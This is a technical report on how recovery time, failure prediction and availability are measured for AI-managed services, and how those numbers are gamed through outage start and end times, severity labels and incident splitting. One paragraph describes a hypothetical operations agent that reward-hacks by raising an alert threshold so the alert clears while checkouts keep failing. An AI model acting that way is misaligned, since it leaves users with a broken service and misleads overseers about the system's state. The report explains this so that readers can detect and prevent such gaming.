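# Resilience metrics for AI-managed systems: how recovery time, failure prediction and response efficiency are measured and gamed

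## What is being measured, and why the numbers can mislead

Resilience metrics measure how well a system keeps working through a disruption and how well it recovers afterwards. Engineers compute them for power grids, metro lines and databases. This report covers computer services, especially AI-managed ones, in which software using machine learning or a language model detects, predicts or repairs failures, alone or with people. Organisations use the metrics to decide whether such software is worth paying for and how much it may do without human approval. Vendors use the same metrics in their advertising.

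### The life of a failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure begins when users no longer get the service they should.

At 09:00, an engineer at an imaginary online shop edits the setting that limits how many connections the checkout software may open to its database, and types 20 instead of 200. This mistake is the fault. It has no effect at first because morning traffic needs fewer than 20 connections. At 18:00 the evening shoppers arrive and requests begin to queue for a free connection, which is the error. At 18:04 some requests start to time out, and from then on one checkout in five fails. An alert goes off at 18:09. By 18:22 someone has found the cause, and at 18:40 the engineer on call diverts part of the traffic to a second data centre, which never received the new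 setting. At 18:47 every checkout works again. Engineers call this diversion mitigation, because it restores service while the wrong setting is still in place. A colleague repairs the fault the next morning by correcting the setting.

Software now takes part at every stage of such an incident. A failure predictor is a model that learns from past measurements which patterns tend to precede trouble. At the shop, it might have detected the growing queue at 18:01 and given three minutes' warning. Alerts are mostly simple rules, such as "page the engineer on call if more than 1% of requests fail for five minutes", which is why the shop's alert came at 18:09. Automatic failover is older and usually involves no machine learning. A program tests each server every few seconds and moves traffic away from any that does not respond. This would not have helped the shop, because all the servers in the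 first data centre shared the wrong setting.

The newest of these tools is the operations agent, an AI agent that investigates and repairs failures in a running service. It is also called an SRE agent, after site reliability engineering, Google's term for keeping services running. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one used on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses from one AI model were stalling midway. A dispatcher program started an agent on the ticket, and 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call then decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to the production accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.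 The 13 minutes are therefore a time to diagnosis, and customers' responses may well still have been stalling when the agent posted it.

Google's AI Operator also acts on incidents. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that it has run on thousands of them. It forms hypotheses about the cause, tests several in parallel and selects a mitigation. A person must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but AI Operator carries it out alone for minor incidents. After a set period, it stops if the alert has cleared and investigates again if it has not.

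It is hard to tell how widely organisations use such agents, since most of the figures come from companies that sell them. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that its agent runs on over 3,000 internal services and has processed more than 1.5 million incidents, "up to 50%" of them resolved without people. AWS reports that nine teams in Amazon's advertising business received an automated root cause analysis on 86% of their tickets in the spring of 2026. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, found that 72% of its respondents use AI agents for IT operations and software delivery, but all 919 of them already lead agentic AI work, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower. In a 2026 survey by Grafana Labs, 77% of practitioners saw value in AI taking action on its own, and 15% did not yet trust it to do so. *AI agents take over incident command as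 alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by December 2026 one vendor was selling an agent to serve as incident commander, who directs everyone else during an outage.

Agents thus seem to investigate incidents routinely at the large cloud companies. It is much less clear how often they make repairs alone, and some of the people closest to the technology were cautious earlier in the year. In the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, called Claude superhuman at reading logs but unreliable about causes. When a broken cache doubled the number of requests, Claude repeatedly mistook the increase for growth in demand and advised adding servers.

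### Three families of measures

The first family of metrics covers recovery. Recovery time runs from a stated start of a disruption to a stated end. For the shop, it is 43 minutes if counted from the first failed checkout until all checkouts work. MTTR, or mean time to recovery, is the average over a set of incidents. The R can also stand for "repair" or "resolve", and the difference is large. If the shop's time were counted until someone corrected the setting, it would run until the next morning. Google reports a mean time to *mitigate*, and by that measure the shop's time would end at 18:47.

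Failure prediction is measured by precision, recall and lead time. Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of failures that the predictor warned of. Suppose a predictor issues 50 warnings in a month with 12 failures, and 10 of the warnings each precede a different failure. Its precision is 20% and its recall is 83%. Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicts. It matters because a person can do little with a correct warning that arrives ten seconds before the failure.

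Measures of response efficiency track the work or money spent on responses, such as engineer-hours per incident, computing cost per diagnosis, and the share of incidents that no person had to touch. The nine Amazon teams cut investigation time by 58%. But in Catchpoint's 2026 survey of reliability engineers, the median level of toil (repetitive manual operations work) rose to 34% from 20% the year before, although many respondents use AI tools widely. Both findings can be true, because time saved on investigation may go into other chores. One of these, according to Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs*, is checking the AI's output.

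### Availability and service targets

Recovery time also feeds into availability, which *Measuring the End-to-End Resilience of Application Deployments in Real-World Communication Networks* (2026) treats as the chance that a service works at an arbitrary point in time. The usual formula is

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

where MTBF, mean time between failures, is the average stretch of working time from the end of one failure to the start of the next. If the shop runs for 30 days between failures (43,200 minutes) and takes 43 minutes to recover, its availability is 43,200 / 43,243, or about 99.9%.

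Halving the recovery time raises availability to 99.95%, and so does doubling the time between failures. A better MTTR can still leave customers no better off if failures become more frequent. Suppose the shop buys an operations agent that halves recovery to 21.5 minutes, but in the same quarter its programmers begin to ship far more AI-written code and failures come every 15 days. MTTR has improved by 50%, but availability is still 99.9%. This combination is plausible, since Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe organisations aiming for up to four times the productivity from AI coding assistants, and give the resulting volume of changes as a reason for automating operations.

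Availability in this form treats a service as either up or down. Many teams prefer to measure what users experience. A service level indicator (SLI) is one such measure, for example the share of checkout requests answered correctly within two seconds. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for an SLI over a period, such as 99.9% of requests in 30 days. Nearly nine in ten organisations in Dynatrace's survey use SLOs somewhere.

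The two approaches give different results for the shop. Over 30 days, the formula gives 99.90%. But only one checkout in five failed during the 43 minutes, equivalent to 8.6 minutes of complete outage, so 99.98% of the month's checkouts succeeded if traffic was steady. If evening traffic is twice the average, the figure drops to 99.96%. All three numbers are correct, so a manager who wants to look good can report the highest.

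### The resilience curve

The up-or-down view leaves out how bad the disruption was at each moment. Engineers show this with a resilience curve, which plots performance against time. The line runs level, drops when the disruption takes hold, reaches a low point and climbs back. (*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) favors the name "performance curve", which is reasonable because the vertical axis shows performance, but the older name has stuck.) For databases, *ResBench* (2025) plots throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. For the shop, the natural measure is the share of checkouts that succeed.

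Recovery time is the width of the dip. The loss to users is its area:

$$\text{loss} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[ P_R(t) - P(t) \right] dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the actual performance, $P_R(t)$ is the reference performance expected without the disruption, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the start and end. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) defines resilience loss this way. The idea comes from earthquake engineering. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) recounts that Bruneau and colleagues added up the degradation of service from the earthquake until full recovery. Power engineers have an equivalent in "customer-hours not served", which *Hierarchical Spline-Based Bayesian Beta-Binomial Regression for Estimating Time-Varying Risk in Power Outages* (2026) describes as the integral of the outage curve over time.

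The shop's dip lasts 43 minutes and is 0.2 deep, so the loss is 43 × 0.2, the same 8.6 outage-minutes as before. At 1,000 checkouts a minute, that is 8,600 failed purchases.

Width (recovery time) and area (loss) can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent responds early to the shop's failure and cuts the share of failed checkouts from 20% to 1% within 10 minutes, but the last 1% takes another hour to clear. Recovery time is now 70 minutes, 63% longer than before, so anyone who judged the agent by MTTR would switch it off. But the loss is 10 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.01 = 2.6 outage-minutes, 70% less than before.

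The area can mislead too, since it can be the same for a deep, short dip and a shallow, very long one, as Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) point out in *RESMETRIC*, a software tool for computing such measures. The difference may hardly matter for a shop that loses the same number of sales either way, but when a self-driving car is avoiding an obstacle, the depth of a dip in its sensors' performance is nearly all that matters. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the measures one can take from a curve into magnitude, duration, integral and rate (how steeply the line falls or climbs), of which MTTR covers only duration.

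### Three ways a score misleads

A badly defined score may measure something other than what readers suppose. Microsoft's counts of its own agent's work are an example. In March 2026 Microsoft reported more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated" and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Elsewhere it reports more than 35,000 incidents "handled autonomously" over nine months, with 50,000 hours saved, or roughly 5,600 a month. Its August figure was 1.5 million incidents "processed". Rapid growth might explain part of the gap, but mitigating, handling and processing an incident are probably different things. The claim that "up to 50%" were resolved without people gives a maximum but no average.

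A bad definition can also be hard to spot when it is part of a formula. Koenig and colleagues compared four machine-learning models that identify gases in a pipe, and scored them on antifragility, the degree to which a system copes better with each new disruption. The model that was never updated after its first training scored highest, even though its accuracy got worse over time and was below the 80% threshold throughout. This happened because the formula measures improvement from one dip to the next, not the level at which the system performs.

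A score may also be too noisy, because it rests on few cases or on cases that vary a great deal. Nine incidents of 20 minutes and one of ten hours have a mean of 78 minutes. If the next month has only 20-minute incidents, MTTR falls by 74% even if nobody has changed anything. AWS reports a 77% improvement in MTTR based on a single disruption at the university WGU, which took 28 minutes to resolve with an agent's help, against an "estimated" two hours without it. Google has enough incidents to run a controlled comparison of response with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause, and it measured a 10% cut in mean time to mitigate with the hypothesis. The tools differ, so the two percentages can't be compared directly, but Google's result is much better evidence. More data would reduce this kind of noise, but it would not correct a bad definition.

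Finally, someone may be optimising the score. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down once officials try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This effect, now known as Goodhart's law, can spoil even a well-defined and precise measure. For example, a company may find that short recovery times go with satisfied customers, and tie bonuses to MTTR. Its engineers may then start closing tickets early and recording trivial incidents that fix themselves, so that short recovery times no longer go with satisfied customers.

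Software can do the same without any bonus. An AI system is reward hacking when it passes the check used to score it without doing the intended task. An operations agent scored on whether an alert clears could, if it had permission, raise the alert's threshold from 1% of failed requests to 30%. The alert would clear within seconds while one checkout in five kept failing. Google prevents much of this by limiting AI Operator to a curated list of tools, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity, with safety checks before each action.

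## Deciding when an outage starts and ends

Anyone measuring recovery time has to choose when the outage starts and ends, and these choices can change the result far more than a faster repair would. For example, an operations agent that silences an alert shortens the measured recovery time only if the outage is counted as over when the alert clears.

For the online shop's outage, the clock could start at the wrong setting (09:00), the first failed checkout (18:04), the alert (18:09) or the declaration of an incident (say, 18:15). It could stop when traffic was diverted (18:40), when full service returned (18:47), when staff finished sorting out half-completed orders (19:30) or when someone closed the ticket (10:00 the next morning). Depending on the choice, the outage lasted between 25 minutes (declaration to diversion) and 25 hours (wrong setting to closed ticket).

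Engineers have names for parts of this period. The definitions below are common, but they vary between companies, so it is safer to check when each part starts and ends than to rely on its name.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First user error (18:04) | First alert (18:09) | 5 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | First alert (18:09) | Someone accepts the alert (18:11) | 2 minutes |
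| Time to mitigate | First user error (18:04) | Users have normal service again (18:47) | 43 minutes |
| Time to resolve | First user error (18:04) | Fault corrected, ticket closed (10:00) | 15 hours 56 minutes |

Starting at the fault is rarely useful, because a defect can sit harmlessly in a system for years and often nobody can date it. Starting at the first user error matches what customers experience, but it requires good records of failed requests. Starting at the alert is easier, because the alerting tool records the time automatically, but it rewards slow alarms. If the shop buys a failure predictor that raises the alarm at 18:01 instead of 18:09, and service still returns at 18:47, the measured recovery time rises from 38 minutes to 46, although customers notice no difference.

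### The AWS outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs that used AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the timeline to the minute.

The trouble began in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which programs use to turn a service's name into network addresses. An AWS program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. One Enactor had fallen far behind and was still applying an old plan when another applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. At about that moment the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it had checked only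 at the start that its plan was newer than the previously applied one. The other Enactor then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. AWS mentions no machine learning in either program.

AWS calls the defect latent and does not say when it entered the software, so nobody outside the company can start a clock at the fault. The official start is 11:48 PM, when connections began to fail. (Even that is slightly soft, since AWS dates the first trouble in its container services to 11:45.)

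Engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 AM and had restored them by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty record. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, still could not launch new ones. The system that manages EC2's physical machines holds a lease on each, and leases had been lapsing while DynamoDB was down. Renewing them took so long that the attempts timed out, and retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and at 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. New servers then came up without working network connections until another backlog cleared at 10:36 AM. EC2 was fully normal at 1:50 PM, and AWS puts the end of the whole event at 2:20 PM. Some clusters of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, stayed unavailable until 4:05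 the next morning.

| Clock stops when | Pacific time | Recovery time from 11:48 PM |
|---|---|---|
| DNS records are correct again | 2:25 AM | 2 h 37 min |
| All customers can reach DynamoDB | 2:40 AM | 2 h 52 min |
| New EC2 servers launch normally | 1:50 PM | 14 h 2 min |
| AWS declares the event over | 2:20 PM | 14 h 32 min |
| The last Redshift clusters work | 4:05 AM, 21 October | 28 h 17 min |

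The longest of these is almost eleven times the shortest. Press reports varied too. Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025) gave 11:49 PM to 2:24 AM, while Converge Digest put the end at 3:01 PM, 41 minutes later than AWS's summary. I don't think any of these figures is wrong.

The right figure for the outage's length depends on the customer. A business whose servers were already running may have lost under three hours, while one that needed extra servers for Monday's traffic lost most of the working day.

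The choice of start time also affects the measured recovery time. The delays in network configuration disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers. The load balancers' errors began at 5:30 AM, AWS's monitoring detected them at 6:52, and engineers ended them at 9:36 by switching off an automatic failover that had been taking healthy machines out of service. Recovery took 4 hours 6 minutes from the first errors but 2 hours 44 minutes from detection, a third less. AWS reports a longer period, ending at 2:09 PM, when engineers switched the failover back on.

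### What contracts and regulators count as downtime

In an uptime agreement, a provider promises a level of availability and pays credits if it falls short. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* (2025) promises 99.99% a month for ordinary tables. For each five-minute interval, AWS calculates the share of requests "processed by DynamoDB" that did not return error code 500 or 503, then averages those shares over the month. An interval with no requests from the customer counts as 100% available.

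A complete outage of 172 minutes in October, which has 44,640 minutes, would mean 99.61% uptime and a credit of 10% of the month's DynamoDB bill. But a program that cannot find DynamoDB's address cannot send it a request, so DynamoDB processes nothing and returns no error code. Read literally, the formula gives 100% uptime for a customer whose connections all failed this way. AWS can grant credits at its discretion when the formula leaves something out, so these customers may still have received them.

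AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) defines EC2 as unavailable when running servers have no external connectivity. In October 2025, launches of new servers failed or were unreliable for 14 hours, but servers that were already running stayed healthy, so those hours don't count as downtime under this definition.

AWS's other database contracts use different tests. The *Amazon Aurora DSQL Service Level Agreement* does count failed connections, but only for minutes when the customer made at least 60 requests and every connection or every transaction failed. The *Amazon SimpleDB Service Level Agreement* counts a five-minute interval as unavailable only if every request in it fails. If one request in five fails for 43 minutes, as at the shop, the DynamoDB formula gives 99.98% for the month and the other two give 100%.

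The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, has stricter timing rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) measures an incident's duration from occurrence to resolution. It measures downtime separately, from when the service becomes fully or partially unavailable until it is back at its earlier level. If work has piled up, downtime continues until the firm has delivered the delayed service. If the shop were a payment company that restored service at 18:47 but finished processing queued payments at 20:15, its downtime would be 2 hours 11 minutes instead of 43 minutes.

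That would cross DORA's threshold of two hours' downtime for services that support critical functions. The alternative threshold is a duration of more than 24 hours. An incident that crosses either one is major only if it also affected critical services and, normally, met a second criterion, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's clients. The start time is the weak point in measuring duration, because a firm that cannot determine when an incident occurred may count from detection, so poor logs can shorten the official duration.

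Electric utilities use the standard IEEE 1366, whose current edition is IEEE (2022). Its main duration measure is SAIDI, the system average interruption duration index:

$$\text{SAIDI} = \frac{\sum_i \text{minutes}_i \times \text{customers interrupted}_i}{\text{customers served}}$$

An older edition, IEEE (2004), gives the example of a day at a utility with 2,000 customers. One interruption cut off 200 customers for 20 minutes, another cut off 700 for 513.5 minutes, and a third cut off 400 for one minute. SAIDI for the day is 181.73 minutes, which excludes the one-minute interruption because the standard treats it as momentary.

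The limit for a momentary interruption is five minutes in IEEE 1366, one minute in Canada, and either three minutes or one minute in parts of Europe, according to Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)*. Excluding interruptions below such a cutoff can make an AI-managed service's mean outage duration rise even when its recovery gets faster. For example, if a service has ten incidents of 8 minutes and two of an hour, the mean is about 17 minutes. If an operations agent then halves the ten short incidents to 4 minutes, a five-minute cutoff excludes them and the mean rises to 60 minutes.

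IEEE 1366 also sets apart major event days, on which SAIDI for the day exceeds a threshold. Utilities calculate the threshold from five years of daily values as

$$T_{\text{MED}} = e^{\alpha + 2.5\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithms of those values. If the logarithms followed a normal distribution, about two days a year would exceed it. The purpose is to keep a hurricane from hiding changes in ordinary performance.

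Excluding major event days can change the figures greatly. In the 2008 figures that Graham (2009) filed for Inter-County Energy, a Kentucky utility, SAIDI was 182.9 minutes with all days included and 96.66 without four major event days. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) that the average American customer lost power for 11 hours in 2024, with major events accounting for 80% of that time. Chronically poor service still shows up after the exclusion. The EIA reports that customers in Puerto Rico lost power for 36 hours in 2025 even without major events, against about two in a typical year on the mainland. No alternative rule is obviously better. In *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method*, Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2016) tested several and found that each made the remaining figures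 steadier for some utilities and more erratic for others.

### Better numbers without faster recovery

Declaring an incident late is perhaps the easiest way to shorten a reported recovery time. If the shop's clock starts at declaration and the engineer waits until 18:22, when the cause is clear, recovery takes 25 minutes instead of 43. AI companies' public status pages also start the clock at declaration. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) studied those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, where time to resolve runs from the status "investigating" to the status "resolved". For a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, that gives three hours, from 17:56 to 20:56. But complaints on Downdetector, a site where users report outages, began rising at around 17:30, so users had problems for about 26 minutes longer than that.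 In 11.55% of the 537 incident reports studied, the operator posted nothing until the incident was over.

An operations agent can accidentally cause a team to declare an outage late. The agent on Amazon's Kiro took more than 13 minutes to post a diagnosis. If a team declares incidents only after reading the diagnosis, its measured recovery time excludes those minutes. The delay shows up as a growing gap between the first failed requests in the server logs and the declaration.

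Lowering an outage's severity can reduce reported downtime because many status pages weight outages by their label. Atlassian's widely used Statuspage counts a partial outage at 30% of its length, and operators cannot change that weight (Atlassian, *Display historical uptime of components*). incident.io counts a partial outage in full but treats "degraded performance" as uptime (incident.io, *Status Pages*, 2025). The shop's 43 minutes could therefore appear as 43 minutes of downtime, 12.9 or none, while the actual loss was 8.6 outage-minutes.

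In April 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, added a "degraded performance" level with zero weight in its uptime calculation. It had a sensible reason, since it had previously labelled even minimal disruptions as partial outages. But the new level includes intermittent errors and slow responses, so uptime figures from before and after the change are not comparable. An OpenAI incident from the same month, *Some users may experience empty response from ChatGPT in web* (2026), carried the same label for 2 hours 25 minutes and would not reduce uptime under GitHub's weights.

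Labels can also change a comparison between companies. In the data of Chu and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 273 outage minutes a month and Claude about 216, or 21% fewer. When partial outages are counted at 30% of their length, the figures are 144 and 70, and Claude has 51% fewer. Anthropic labelled 28 of Claude's 30 outages partial, while OpenAI labelled 42 of ChatGPT's 70 partial. Claude's outages may have affected fewer users, or Anthropic may have applied the label more freely, and the status pages don't show which. Inside a company, the edit history of the severity field is better evidence, as is a shift towards milder labels while the number of failed requests stays the same. Financial firms in the EU must also notify their regulator if they decide that an incident they reported as major never was, which leaves another record of the change, according to the copy of DORA's reporting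 rules on the website Glama.

Splitting one long incident into several lowers the mean recovery time. AWS describes its October outage as one event with three periods of impact: 2 hours 52 minutes for DynamoDB, 8 hours 39 minutes for the load balancers, and 11 hours 25 minutes for launching servers. If AWS had recorded three incidents, the mean would have been 7 hours 39 minutes, 47% below the 14 hours 32 minutes for the whole event. Splitting can be detected because it would also have tripled the number of incidents, shortening the time between failures, and left tickets with overlapping times or a common cause. DORA addresses one version of this by counting smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause as a single major incident if they occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria for one.

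A company can shorten its reported recovery times by closing tickets when it deploys a fix, before engineers have checked that the fix holds. Chu and colleagues found that this checking took from 44% of resolution time for Anthropic's developer console to 83% for Character.AI, so closing early could cut reported times by roughly those shares. If the fix then fails, the company opens a new ticket and the timing restarts from zero. An auditor can look for reopened tickets, new tickets on the same service within hours, and requests that failed after the stated end of the outage.

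Organisations can also widen their exclusions, usually for a plausible reason. When an outside AI model fails, GitHub now records the incident under a separate "Copilot AI Model Providers" component instead of under Copilot, its coding assistant. Many Copilot features let users switch models, so one model's failure may do little harm, but anyone who depends on that model still has an outage that Copilot's own uptime omits. Readers can spot such a change from a dated revision to the written definition, or from a growing gap between the figures with and without exclusions if the organisation publishes both. In Inter-County Energy's report, the form marks the figure without exclusions as optional.

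### Comparing status pages with outside measurements

Since operators decide what to post, several researchers have looked for independent evidence. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compared official reports with user complaints on the website Outage Report. Four of GitHub's five major failures overlapped with complaints, but only two of AWS's four did, and many minor failures had no match. Most failures had low severity in the operators' reports, while complaints suggested medium severity. This comparison is rough, because the researchers derived the first rating from labels and affected services, and the second from the number of complaints.

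User complaints can also misdate the start of an outage. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 AM UTC, but no complaints arrived until people in Europe started work. Complaints would therefore have put the start later than GitHub did, the reverse of the ChatGPT case. Growing use may also explain some of the rise in Downdetector's high-disruption days for AI platforms, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports went from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

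Automatic probes send test requests at fixed intervals, so they don't depend on users' habits. The intervals have to be short. Naldi (2014) warned in *A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"* that infrequent probing misses short outages and distorts the length of others. A probe every ten minutes has a 60% chance of missing a complete outage of four minutes. Partial failures are even harder to catch. Four or five such probes would fall within the shop's 43 minutes, and with only one request in five failing, there is a chance of between 33% and 41% that they all succeed.

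Probing an AI service can also distort the measurement. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) defines availability as the share of requests that a provider served, allowing for retries, and cautions that rapid probing can trigger the provider's rate limits. The measured figure may then be lower than the uptime other customers get. A probe that checks only status codes can instead overstate availability. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists incorrect status codes and errors delivered partway through a streamed answer among the ways a nominally working AI service can fail. A probe has to check the answer itself to detect these failures, and an uptime agreement that counts only codes 500 and 503 would omit them.

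## Telling whether recovery times have improved

An organisation's MTTR can fall by a third from one quarter to the next by chance, even if the organisation always starts and stops the clock at the same points. A fall in MTTR is therefore weak evidence that an operations agent, or anything else, has made recovery faster. To detect an improvement, an organisation needs a better summary of its recovery times and usually many more incidents than it has.

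### What a few long incidents do to the mean

Incident durations have a long right tail, meaning that most incidents are short and a few are very long. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, 53% of the incidents in VOID's 2021 report were over within two hours. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) mentions an incident at the video company Wistia that lasted 116 hours, but it was an update to some logs and nobody there was very worried about it.

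Suppose the online shop has ten incidents in a quarter, lasting 8, 12, 15, 22, 30, 43, 55, 80, 150 and 585 minutes. The mean is 100 minutes, although eight of the ten incidents were shorter, and the longest accounts for 58.5% of the total. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 36.5 minutes. The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the durations and converting the result back into minutes, is 42 minutes.

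The next quarter could go two ways. In the first, the shop buys an operations agent that makes every incident 20% shorter. Without it, nine incidents would have taken as long as before and the worst would have taken 900 minutes, which the agent cuts to 720. In the second, the shop buys nothing, the same nine incidents take as long as before, and the worst happens to last 285 minutes.

| Minutes | First quarter | Next quarter, with the agent | Next quarter, nothing changed |
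|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (MTTR) | 100 | 105 | 70 |
| Median | 36.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| Geometric mean | 42 | 35 | 39 |

According to MTTR, the agent made recovery 5% slower, and doing nothing made it 30% faster. The median and the geometric mean do much better here, but the example makes them look more reliable than they are because nine of the ten incidents stay the same. Real recovery times all vary, and no summary of only ten incidents is reliable.

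### Google's simulation

The best-known attempt to measure how often MTTR would mislead a real company is Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, which Google published in 2021. It uses incident records from three companies, labelled A, B and C. Some of the data came from Google and the rest from other companies' public status pages. The records contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

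Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times to see how often each result occurs. For each company, it worked as follows:

1. Divide a set of the company's incidents at random into two groups.
2. Make every incident in one group 10% shorter, as if the company had bought a product that always works.
3. Subtract that group's MTTR from the other group's. A positive difference means that MTTR improved.
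4. Repeat with new random groups, and count how often MTTR improved and by how much.

The groups ranged from about 50 to 300 incidents. FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, a blog post from a seller of incident-management software, quotes the main results:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
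| Simulations in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

For Companies A and B, MTTR moved in the wrong direction almost half the time. This was less common for Company C, probably because it had more incidents, but a manager there would still have had a one in five chance of concluding that a working product had slowed recovery.

Davidovič also compared groups of incidents without shortening any of them. The second group's MTTR will then be lower about half the time by chance, so the size of these false improvements is what matters. He concluded that "many simulated universes would make you believe that the MTTR got much shorter". We can estimate how many for Company B, where the median incident lasted 67 minutes and 5% lasted longer than 528. If the durations are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and each group has 50 incidents, MTTR falls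 by 10% or more in nearly four comparisons out of ten with no real change, so a product that does nothing could appear to work for many customers.

He found that the median and the 95th percentile (the duration that 5% of incidents exceed) did not work well either. The geometric mean worked well, but only with 500 or more incidents. He allowed that a very large change, such as an 80% cut, still shows up, and that some organisations have enough failures for stable averages, as the storage company Backblaze does with its hard disks.

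### The VOID's call to retire MTTR

Courtney Nash, who started the VOID, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR came out longer about a third of the time, even though half of the incidents had been shortened. One company had thousands of incidents and came closer to showing the true 10% cut, but Nash writes in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that even its results were sometimes wrong. She also points out that a company can only get more data for MTTR by having more incidents, which nobody wants.

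The VOID's 2022 report, which drew on nearly 10,000 incident reports from close to 600 organisations, recommended retiring MTTR and using other measures, such as SLOs and the number of people and teams involved in each incident. The magazine CSO quotes the report's finding that cutting incident durations by 10% did not reliably lower MTTR "regardless of sample size". This seems too strong, since the largest company in Nash's data came close to showing a reliable fall. If durations are lognormal, the mean does become stable with enough incidents, but few companies have that many.

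The replication makes it less likely that Davidovič happened to choose three unusual companies. But it is not independent evidence, because it uses the same method and any data with a tail this long would give a similar result.

The VOID also found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity, apart from tiny effects at two companies. Nash took this to mean that long incidents are no worse than short ones. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because most of the severity ratings are operators' own status-page labels, which may be arbitrary enough to hide a real link. Also, for a given share of failed requests, a longer outage harms users more.

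Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post by Lorin Hochstein, goes further and argues that trends in MTTR contain no useful information. Hochstein believes that incident durations follow a power law, which has an even heavier tail than the lognormal. He simulated a team with 25 incidents a month, drawing durations from a power law with a mean of 15 minutes. Monthly MTTR began below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, improved steadily until the eighth, stayed low until the eleventh and then shot up. The underlying distribution never changed, though a manager could easily have found an explanation for each movement. MTTR was also far below the true mean in most months, because much of that mean comes from very long incidents that most months don't contain.

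A power law with a tail this heavy has infinite variance, so the usual sample-size formulas do not apply to its mean. But Hochstein acknowledges that the data are invented. Hochstein suggests that readers check whether a few long incidents cause most of their downtime, and treats a yes as a sign of a power law. This test cannot distinguish a power law from a lognormal distribution, because if Company B's durations are lognormal, the longest fifth of its incidents still account for about two thirds of the total time.

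Managers still ask for MTTR. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, say reliability engineers can't simply tell the business to stop measuring it without offering something else.

### How many incidents a fair comparison needs

Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, agrees that organisations should drop MTTR but thinks they should keep measuring durations. The size of the noise is known, so one can calculate how many incidents are needed to detect a change despite it. Benninghoff compares the logarithms of the durations, which reduces the influence of very long incidents. The 585-minute incident is 13.6 times as long as the 43-minute one, but its natural logarithm is only 1.7 times as large (6.37 against 3.76).

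The calculation takes a few steps. Let $r$ be the ratio of the new typical duration to the old one, so that $r = 0.8$ for a 20% cut. If every incident gets shorter by the same proportion, every logarithm shifts by $\ln r$, and so does their average. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the logarithms, and $n$ the number of incidents in each period. Chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary, with a standard error of

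$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

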